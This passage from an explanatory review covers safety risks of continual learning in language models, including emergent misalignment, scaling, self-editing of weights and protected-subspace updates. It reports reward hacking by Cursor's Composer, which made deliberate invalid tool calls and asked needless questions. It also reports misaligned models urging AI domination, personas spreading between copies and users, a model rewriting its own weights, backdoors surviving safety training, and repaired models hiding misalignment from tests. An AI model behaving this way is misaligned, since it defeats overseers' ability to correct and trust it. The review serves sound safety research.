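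The skull experiment can't settle this, because each network learned only one picture. It also doesn't show that gradient descent causes the entanglement. Earlier work found that Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target picture, so the open-ended way people explored Picbreeder may matter more than the training method.

### One trait behind many behaviours

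Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others offered harmful or violent advice. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from weakened refusals because the model produces harmful content that nobody asked for.

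The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 6% on a wider set of 48. As a control, the researchers in the original study presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code had hardly changed, so the difference seemed to come from what the examples implied about whoever wrote them.

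The leading explanation is that the model learned many personas from its pretraining text. Training on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious or reckless persona, and the same trait then affects the model's answers on every subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that this happens because it is easier for training to make the model broadly bad than to make it bad in only one domain.

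In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for such personas with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a long list of candidate features. They compared models before and after fine-tuning and found several features linked to misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the effect most strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening individual features caused as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate close to normal. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment,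 but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did, so the format of the training data evidently matters as well as its content.

Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training begins. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model read the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The subspaces found from these differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

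That is strong causal evidence in one model, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Since the task was to give bad advice, a model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to learn it. The experiment doesn't show whether the subspace encodes misalignment in particular or the ability to portray any bad character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern like this. Changing only the format of the training data,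 for instance from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether different harmful datasets push a model in the same direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing a direction found in one misaligned model also reduces misalignment in models trained on other data. Li and colleagues found that this worked for similar datasets but not for dissimilar ones. In an Olmo model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. The medical model's misalignment rate was 4.5%. It fell to 1.3% when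 they removed the model's own direction and rose to 15.3% when they removed the insecure-code direction instead.

These results rule out a single evil switch that every harmful dataset turns on equally, but they are compatible with a weaker persona account, in which training strengthens a trait mostly in contexts that resemble the training data. The fine-tuned models in which Nadaf found a common direction had all been trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on bad advice. Insecure code is still difficult to explain, because Nadaf found that it belonged to the same persona subspace before fine-tuning. A common direction also may not mean a common mechanism, since *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that different components could produce it in different models.

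### How well the effect replicates

Emergent misalignment is real, but its strength varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training. Their score divides the increase in bad answers by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. The scores showed no clear relationship with model size.

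Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA training left many of its components untouched, so its result may be weak evidence of how robust newer models are. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

The original insecure-code result was fragile in these models. On the eight questions from the original study, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average, although the broader tests detected more discrimination. Nadaf failed to reproduce the control. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original pattern. This weakens the case that implied intent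 explains the effect, at least in a model of that size.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. In the persona-features study, Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recovery at first, but attributes most of it to a difference in response lengths between the harmful and harmless datasets. Dubiński and colleagues, as described in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts resembling the original training data. A repaired model could therefore pass an ordinary safety test and still behave badly on such prompts.

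### Matching the remedy to the cause

The cause of a disturbance determines what a developer can do about it.

| What the behaviours have in common | Remedy that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Remove the overlapping part of the update | Someone has to find the directions, and they may move |
| The same weights | Put new learning in separate weights, or limit changes to important ones | Separate weights can still change the output |
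| A general trait | Change what the training data implies, or hold the trait steady during training | The new task may need the trait |

A developer can remove a separate module, such as a LoRA adapter, but Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that no procedure can reliably undo a change to shared weights without a saved copy of the earlier weights. A module trained on bad advice can still strengthen a bad persona until someone removes it.

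In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace from the activations prevented broad misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradients had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% in ordinary training. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two experiments trained different sets of weights. Even so, the model learned the trait although its updates could not move along the subspace that represented it. Nadaf argues that the weight directions blocked in this test barely overlapped with the ones fine-tuning uses to write the trait.

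Nadaf then took a different subspace from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned, and blocked new training from using it. This shifted the model's preferences away from misaligned answers more than blocking a random subspace did, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. A developer therefore can't determine which weight changes to forbid just by finding a safety-related direction in a model's activations.

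## Whether greater capability raises the risk

Most of the experiments on weakened refusals used small models. The systems that developers would most like to keep training after release are much larger and can do much more, and there is a case that post-deployment learning is more dangerous in them. It rests on four premises:

1. Capable models are more entangled, so each update disturbs more of their other behaviour.
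2. They learn more after release, from data that nobody chose for safety.
3. They can shape their own learning, by reflecting on their goals, passing values between copies or editing their own weights.
4. The same safety drift does more harm in a system that can do more.

Each premise could be true or false regardless of the others. Greater harm from each failure would raise the risk even if drift did not increase with capability, but a large enough fall in drift could outweigh the added harm. Capability is hard to measure, so most studies compare models by their number of weights, although training data and methods also affect capability.

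### More features and more dimensions

The argument that entanglement grows with capability starts with the number of features a model has to encode. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that this number grows with the model's capacity because internet text contains a long tail of useful concepts. This is consistent with the finding that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries of features for larger models. It is also consistent with a toy-model result from Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*. Their narrow networks gave only some features a direction of appreciable strength, while wide enough networks represented all of them.

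A wider network also has more dimensions in which to keep features apart. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the effect in four families of open models with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They looked at the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word), and treated each token's row as the direction of one feature. For rows scaled to length 1, the average squared overlap roughly followed

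$$\text{average of } (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \propto \frac{1}{m}$$

where m is the model's width. A typical overlap therefore shrinks with the square root of the width. If the width quadruples, an update along one feature's direction disturbs the readout of any other single feature about half as much. None of the models escaped overlap altogether, and all of them were in strong superposition.

These two trends work against each other. Suppose n features all have length 1 and every pair has a squared overlap of 1/m. The capacity measure from Masip and colleagues, which shows how much space a feature has to itself, then comes to about

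$$C \approx \frac{1}{1 + n/m}$$

With ten times as many features as dimensions, C is about 0.09 at any width. Doubling both the features and the dimensions would shrink the overlaps between pairs of features but leave the total interference unchanged. Since the number of features in a large language model is unknown, smaller overlaps don't show that entanglement is falling.

The measurements are also limited to the final matrix and don't identify what happens in the layers before it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Liu and colleagues observe that models between 70 and 700 billion weights seem to have grown mainly by adding layers. Extra layers don't give features more dimensions, and in Masip and colleagues' small networks they made forgetting worse.

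Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured interference between gradients, which is closer to what matters for an update. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and added an artificial task, comparing pairs of tokens, that such text is unlikely to contain. In one version, 100 examples of the task appeared once every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, the researchers compared the gradient that would improve performance on it with the gradient from the ordinary text. In a 20-million-weight model, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a 1-billion-weight model, it averaged less than 0.0001, so the gradients were almost orthogonal. Larger models also retained more of the task between one set of examples and the next.

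This is the best evidence against growing entanglement, but it may not carry over to learning after release. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a task changes the network only through the part that the network has not yet learned. A large model learns common tasks so well that their gradients become weak, which leaves rare tasks undisturbed. A new task after release starts with a strong gradient because the model hasn't learned it yet. The study also followed only one artificial task at this level of detail, in models far smaller than current ones.

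### Whether larger models forget less

Andrew Lampinen, who also worked on that study, argues more broadly in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Lampinen credits scale and pretraining with reducing the problem but not eliminating it.

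Studies comparing forgetting across model sizes have produced conflicting results. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned for translation forgot much less than a 0.5-billion-weight model from the same family. But *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same trade-off between new and earlier abilities at every size. Models lost a lot of earlier ability by the time they reached high accuracy on a new science task. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting grew with size.

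*The Importance of Being Lazy* offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes "lazy" training, which barely changes a network's features, from "rich" training, which changes them a lot. Extra width reduced forgetting only when it made training lazier. Networks whose features changed a lot forgot quickly, especially when the tasks were very different, and making them wider didn't help. If this holds for language models, size protects old behaviour when new training requires only small adjustments. A model learning an unfamiliar task may need to change its features a lot, and size would then give much less protection.

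Training settings may matter more than size. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reported forgetting, including lower scores on safety tests, and found that it still occurred in a model with 14 billion weights. But with suitable settings, the model learned about as much and forgot little or nothing.

Capability also comes from longer pretraining, which can make weights more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, added random noise of a fixed size to small models at different stages of pretraining. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, and fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on standard tests than a copy taken at 2.3 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such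 decline over the same range, so greater size may delay the problem. Developers can also choose a pretraining method that makes the weights less sensitive to change. One such method cut forgetting by 80% in a comparison reported in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

Most of these studies measured general abilities, but *TamperBench* (2026) tested safety and reports that models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights lost their safeguards under harmful fine-tuning about as badly as models with 8 billion.

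Emergent misalignment may get worse as models get larger. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each open model with a copy trained on secure code. Larger models tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67). Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest dense model had 70 billion weights, so they may have missed an effect that becomes reliable only in much larger models. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs that produced it, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

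The claim that more capable models are more entangled is therefore unproven. Gradient interference seems to decrease as models get larger in ordinary pretraining, but the safety results contain no evidence that larger models are safer to update.

### Learning from users' reactions

The premise about uncurated data is easier to check, because one company has described a working system. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on user interactions. Software in the editor records how users respond, for example whether they keep the model's changes to their code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns the responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.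 The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor works at this speed so that the data comes from the version of the model it is about to update, or one very close to it. Feedback on an older version would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the result by giving different users different versions. Changes written by the updated model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but a company that can make such gains several times a day has a strong reason to keep updating its model.

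The same loop taught Composer to cheat. A coding model often has to call tools, such as a command that reads a file. Cursor originally threw away any example containing an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for failing a task if it had made one. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. For example, if a good edit scores 1 point, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model does best by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good, even if the user's request was clear. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

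Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. This argument holds for failures that users notice and dislike. It is much less reassuring about flattery, or about helping with a request the model should have refused, because the user may be pleased with the result. The only test suite Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark.

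Some evidence suggests that greater capability raises the risk. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, scoring higher on the measured reward while doing worse on the real goal. In a study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models were also more susceptible to poisoned training data. But in another study, a 6.9-billion-weight model over-optimised its reward less than a 1-billion-weight one.

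Capable systems will probably also learn more while in use. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, treats this as a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at the model's assigned job. The essays compare it to human work, where people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often become more manipulative. These changes can happen without anyone intending them, because the job rewards them.

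### When safety training is no longer last

Developers have usually done safety training near the end of a model's training, so no later training overwrites it. Subramani and colleagues call this a last-mover advantage. A model that keeps learning after release loses this protection. Lampinen's observation that models survive several stages of training is less reassuring for such a model, because developers choose the order of those stages and can repair any damage before release.

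Another safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. A frozen model can absorb only a limited amount of that material during a conversation, but a continual learner could build up the missing knowledge over months. Filtering its new data would help, but an attacker could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a complete fine-tuning dataset.

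One response is to keep repeating the safety training. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could give a model a small amount of character training every day before redeploying it. Character training teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of behaving, and the hope is that stronger versions will make those values hard to override. Chan objects in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that the reinforcement learning used for alignment is too large and expensive to repeat continually. But a full repeat may not be necessary, because ten safety examples restored refusals after one short run of harmless fine-tuning.

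How much correction a larger model needs depends on the problem. Canale models the effort required to reach a fixed safety target as

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

where N is the size of the model and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences. A model ten times larger would need slightly less effort for the first problem and about three times as much for the second. For flattery the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to place on either side of 1. These figures come from a pilot with one simple training method, and the effort grew faster among the larger models, so they can't be safely extended to frontier systems.

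Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. General safety training, done without knowledge of the trigger, failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. Repeated safety training may likewise be good at correcting known drift but much worse when nobody has noticed the drift.

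Strong initial training may not be enough to preserve a model's safety behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models lost more alignment when trained on insecure code if they were better aligned at the start, but they caution that this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Continual learning could also help with alignment. If a deployed model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could correct it quickly, which might work better than the common fix of adding another instruction to its prompt. Subramani and colleagues raise this possibility but say it is unclear whether methods that teach a model new skills will work equally well for teaching it better values.

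### Reflecting on goals and passing them on

Besides learning whatever its users and developers reward, a model might change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo calls one version of this "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. For example, a person who believes that lying and cruelty are wrong might conclude that what really matters is reducing suffering. That could lead them to care more about animals or, in an extreme form, to believe that killing everyone would be justified because it would end all suffering.

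Subramani and colleagues expect capable agents to question their goals because doing so is useful. An agent working on a long task has to check whether each intermediate goal is still worth pursuing, and it may eventually question its main goals too. A continual learner can store its conclusions in its notes or weights, where they affect its later behaviour.

This prediction has little experimental support so far. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another essay in the sequence, treats two objections as plausible. Agents may reflect only on their strategies and leave their main goals unchanged, or alignment training may give them motives good enough to survive reflection. The essay proposes experiments that could help settle the question. In one, researchers would train a model to have conflicting goals in different contexts, put it in a situation where all of them apply, and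 see how its goals change as it reasons about the conflict. Some changes in values would be welcome, since people often make moral progress by reflecting on their values and revising them.

Values could also spread between copies of a model, because copies that share a memory bank or receive the same weight updates can influence one another directly. Alex Mallen, whose argument the sequence discusses, thinks some values would spread especially well. A copy whose goal is long-term influence has a reason to give future copies the same goal, whereas a copy whose only goal is to finish its current task does not. An early, indirect form of this spread has already appeared, in which chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that would bring out the same persona in other conversations.

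The main reply to both concerns is that an agent's memory can be readable, so a person or another model can search its notes for signs that its goals are changing. Lasting memory may also help an honest model explain its past actions more accurately. But storing memory as text adds a risk, because an agent defined by a few text files can reproduce itself by copying them, without anyone stealing its weights.

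It is also unclear whether text memory will be enough. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites an online poll in which most respondents expected the first AI capable of replacing an office worker to keep its memory in text files. The essay also cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changing the weights. If Byrnes is right, the most capable learners will need weight updates, which are the hardest to read and limit.

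### A model that edited its own weights

A model can shape its learning most directly by changing its own weights, and one has now done so. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights. Each model received its graded answers to mathematics problems and could write code, inspect its activations and test an edited version of itself up to 20 times. The software blocked gradients and ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

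One of the tools changed a weight matrix W as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$$

This is a partial projection, which removes a fraction α of the matrix's output along the direction u. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix's original output is (2, 1), removing 5% of the part along u gives (1.94, 0.92).

The 27-billion-weight model used this tool in an early session. It found that most of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, while 96% of the ones it finished were correct. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, identified the direction at layer 8 that separated them, and weakened it by 5%. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

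Later sessions added a final check on problems that the model couldn't use while designing its edit. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. It changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of space before they were finished. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from finishing more answers, and there was no sign that the model had learned new mathematics.

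| Model size | What it did to its own weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | No change |
| 4 billion | Added random noise | Solved no problems in its own tests, then withdrew the edits |
| 9 billion | Added random noise and submitted the edit | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27 billion | Measured a difference, edited and tested | Accuracy rose by up to 6.6 points |

This supports the claim that capable models can do more to shape their own learning, at least within one family of models. However, Fan and colleagues chose the goal and supplied the tools, so the study doesn't show that a model would edit itself unprompted. Each session also started from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate as they would in a model that kept rewriting itself. Accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't show how the edits affected refusals. The method would work on any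 direction the model can measure, which could include one its refusals depend on.

The edits have an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, because each one is a short program that people can read and reverse. A developer could require approval before any edit takes effect. But reading the program wouldn't reveal all its side effects, so the developer would still have to test the edited model. The ability is not confined to the leading laboratories, since the model that succeeded was an open one of moderate size.

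### The same drift with greater consequences

The claim that drift does more harm in a more capable system needs the least evidence. The expected harm depends on how many harmful requests a model receives, what share of them it answers and how much damage each answer can do. Suppose the share rises from 1% to 5%. The extra answers add little danger if the model can only repeat what is in a textbook, but they could do very serious harm if it can plan and carry out an attack on a computer network.

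Learning after release can increase both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how much damage results. In the scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the coding assistant's refusals weaken as users push back. The assistant also learns from security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons, and over six months it becomes more knowledgeable about exploiting those flaws. A test run before release would then underestimate both how much harm the assistant could do and how often it would comply.

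A more capable model need not cause more harm if developers limit what it can reach while it is still changing. Subramani and colleagues think companies may keep agents with unbounded, opaque updates mostly for internal use and give the public regular snapshots, each frozen and tested before release. Customers would then use the same version that was tested for safety, but they would have to wait for the next snapshot to benefit from anything the agent had learned since.

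Snapshots protect the public better than they protect the developer, whose staff would be working with the version that is still changing. Competition could also undermine the arrangement. The essays predict that once continual learning is widespread, someone will release an open model with unbounded updates, and that if it is much more capable than the bounded ones, other companies will be under pressure to follow. Chan considers current safety evaluations too expensive to run continually, so a developer that tested every version thoroughly could not release one every five hours, as Cursor does, unless the tests became much cheaper.

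## How orthogonal and protected-subspace updates work

A full safety test after every update is expensive, so a developer might prefer updates that can't move a model in the directions its safety depends on. Orthogonal and protected-subspace updates are meant to do this using the projection from the two-weight example, which subtracts the part of an update that lies along a chosen direction. In a real model, the developer first has to find these directions, and the methods differ mainly in where the developer looks for them.

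### The general algorithm

Most of the methods are variations on one procedure:

1. Collect examples of the behaviour to protect, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. Researchers typically use a few hundred.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient of the model's output, which points in the direction in which the output changes fastest.
3. Convert these gradients into an orthonormal basis, a set of arrows that each have length 1, are all at right angles to one another, and span the same subspace. Store the arrows as the columns of a matrix U.
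4. At each step of training on the new task, calculate the ordinary gradient g and subtract the part that lies in the protected subspace.
5. Move the weights using what remains.
6. Re-estimate U from the updated model if the important directions may have changed.

The subtraction in step 4 is

$$\tilde g = g - UU^{\top}g$$

Uᵀg is the list of dot products between g and each protected arrow. Multiplying that list by U scales each arrow by its dot product and adds the results, which gives the part of g that lies in the protected subspace.

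Step 3 matters because raw gradients overlap. Suppose the examples give the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Together they span the whole plane, so no part of an update should remain. But if the developer starts with the update g = (1, 0) and subtracts its projection onto each direction separately, the result is (−0.36, −0.48), which is orthogonal to neither. The Gram–Schmidt procedure avoids this by removing each new direction's overlap with the earlier ones before storing it, which here turns the second direction into (0, 1).

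The procedure comes from *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to help small image classifiers remember earlier tasks. The researchers stored gradients of the network's score for the correct answer instead of gradients of the loss, because the loss gradient is close to zero for an example the network has already learned well and so contains little information about what to preserve. Loss gradients would have the same problem with a model that refuses confidently.

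Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the storage required and the computation per step both grow with the number of gradients multiplied by the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers. Later researchers have therefore looked for more compact ways to describe the protected subspace.

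### Why a small step leaves the protected behaviour alone

Let f be the score that a model gives to refusing one particular request, and let ∇f be the gradient of that score. After a small projected step,

$$f(\theta - \eta\tilde g) \approx f(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla f\cdot\tilde g$$

If ∇f lies in the protected subspace, it equals Uk for some list of amounts k. The columns of U are orthonormal, so UᵀU is the identity matrix, and

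$$\nabla f\cdot\tilde g = k^{\top}U^{\top}(g - UU^{\top}g) = k^{\top}(U^{\top}g - U^{\top}g) = 0$$

To first order, the refusal score therefore doesn't change, whatever the new task is. This guarantee depends on several assumptions.

The step has to be small because the approximation leaves out a term that grows with the square of η. Halving the step size cuts the error from one step to about a quarter. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made their method less effective. They also had to keep using gradients computed before the new training began, because they assumed the old data was no longer available. A developer who keeps the safety examples can recompute U, though errors may still build up between estimates.

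The basis also has to be complete. If ∇f has a part r outside the protected subspace, the step changes the refusal score by about −η r · g. The projection does not limit this change, and the new task's gradient g may have a large component along r.

The stored examples have to represent the behaviour that the developer wants to preserve. A request in another language, or one disguised as fiction, is protected to first order only if its gradient is a linear combination of the stored gradients.

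Finally, the weights have to move in the direction of the projected gradient. Many developers train with Adam, which can change that direction because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. Suppose the protected arrow is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (0.8, −0.6). If Adam evens out the entries to (1, −1), the dot product with the protected arrow is −0.2 instead of zero. A developer can fix this by projecting the update after Adam has rescaled it.

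Under stronger assumptions, the guarantee holds for more than a single small step. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network's output behaves like a linear function of its weights. The gradients then stay the same throughout training, so curvature causes no error in the approximation. Real networks only approximate this regime, and Bennani and colleagues stress that changes in the kernel matter in practice.

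### What the protection costs

The earlier example of overlapping features shows how this protection can weaken task learning. A unit reads a task feature along a = (1, 0) and a safety feature along s = (0.6, 0.8), and ordinary training changes its weights by 0.5a. The overlap between the two directions is 0.6, so the part of the update along s is 0.3s, or (0.18, 0.24). Subtracting it leaves (0.32, −0.24). This update doesn't change the safety readout, since 0.32 × 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.8 = 0, but it raises the task readout by 0.32 instead of 0.5.

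The unit has lost 36% of the intended learning, which is the square of the overlap. The same rule holds for any gradient and any protected subspace. A small projected step lowers the new task's loss by about η g · g̃. Farajtabar and colleagues show that g · g̃ equals the squared length of g̃, so the step still helps the new task unless the projection has removed everything. Let c be the length of the removed part divided by the length of g. By Pythagoras' theorem,

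$$g\cdot\tilde g = \|\tilde g\|^2 = (1-c^2)\,\|g\|^2$$

An overlap of c therefore reduces the progress from each step by the fraction c², which is 1% for an overlap of 0.1 and 81% for an overlap of 0.9.

Longer training can make up for some of the loss. To gain the full 0.5 on its task, the unit could move by (0.5, −0.375), which still leaves the safety readout unchanged. But this update is 25% longer than the original, and the extra movement is in a direction that doesn't improve the task and could disturb some other behaviour. If c is 1, the projection removes the whole gradient, so longer training won't help.

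Each direction the developer adds to make U more complete leaves the model less room to learn. If the protected directions are orthonormal, the total fraction of the gradient lost is the sum of its squared overlaps with them. In a space of d dimensions, a random gradient loses an average of 1/d to each protected direction, so k directions remove an average of k/d. With 5,120 dimensions, protecting one direction removes about 0.02% of the learning, protecting 512 removes 10%, and protecting all 5,120 leaves nothing. Real gradients aren't random, and a task that uses the same features as refusal will lose more than this average.

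In *ELLA*, Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues raise a related problem with giving each new task its own orthogonal LoRA module. The modules use up a limited number of directions, and new tasks can't reuse general knowledge learned from earlier ones. Their alternative discourages overlap mainly where earlier updates were large and allows it elsewhere. That makes sense for a series of related tasks but is riskier for safety, because a direction that changed little in earlier training could still matter for refusals.

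### Finding directions in the weights

One way to choose U is to protect the directions with the largest eigenvalues in the Fisher information matrix. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps enough directions to account for 90% of the eigenvalues' total and re-estimates them after each new subject the model learns. A matrix estimated from 500 examples has at most 500 directions with nonzero eigenvalues, and a developer can find these without writing out the whole matrix.

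This choice also makes it possible to estimate how much the projection misses. Let μ be the largest eigenvalue that the developer left out. An update d with no component in the protected directions then satisfies

$$\tfrac12 d^{\top}Fd \le \tfrac12\mu\,\|d\|^2$$

The left side is the usual estimate of how far the model's output probabilities move. Protecting more directions lowers μ but leaves less room for the update. The estimate is still local, so it is reliable only for small updates. Confident refusals also have small gradients, so the matrix mostly describes the model's least confident refusals. Those may be the easiest to lose, but the method could leave unprotected some directions that support the confident ones.

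Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), described in *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026), needs no safety examples. It uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value gives the strength of that connection. OSFT freezes the strongest pieces and trains the weakest. The researchers argue that large singular values tend to correspond to directions in which the loss curves sharply, so changing the weights along those directions would cause the most forgetting. But OSFT chooses which pieces to protect by their strength, and refusals may depend partly on weaker ones.

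OSFT's implementation protects the frozen pieces more strictly than the projection formula in the paper. Suppose a layer connects its first input to its first output with strength 3, and its second input to its second output with strength 0.5. The formula blocks changes only to the connection of strength 3. It would still allow a new connection from the first input to the second output, which would alter the layer's response to an input it relies on. The implementation trains only the weak pieces and keeps both their input and output directions at right angles to the frozen ones, so only the second input's connection to the second output can change.

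In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue that safety usually depends on combinations of weights rather than individual ones. If it depends on movement along (0.6, 0.8), freezing only one of the two weights doesn't protect it, because changing the other can still cause damage. Their method, WSR-Tune, uses the model's activations on safety examples to choose new axes, rewrites the weights as coordinates along them, and freezes the coordinates that most affect the safety loss. In one comparison, freezing 10% of these coordinates protected safety better than freezing 50% of the original weights. If one of the new axes were exactly (0.6, 0.8), freezing its coordinate would be the same as removing the part of every update that lies along that axis.

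### Protecting what goes into a layer

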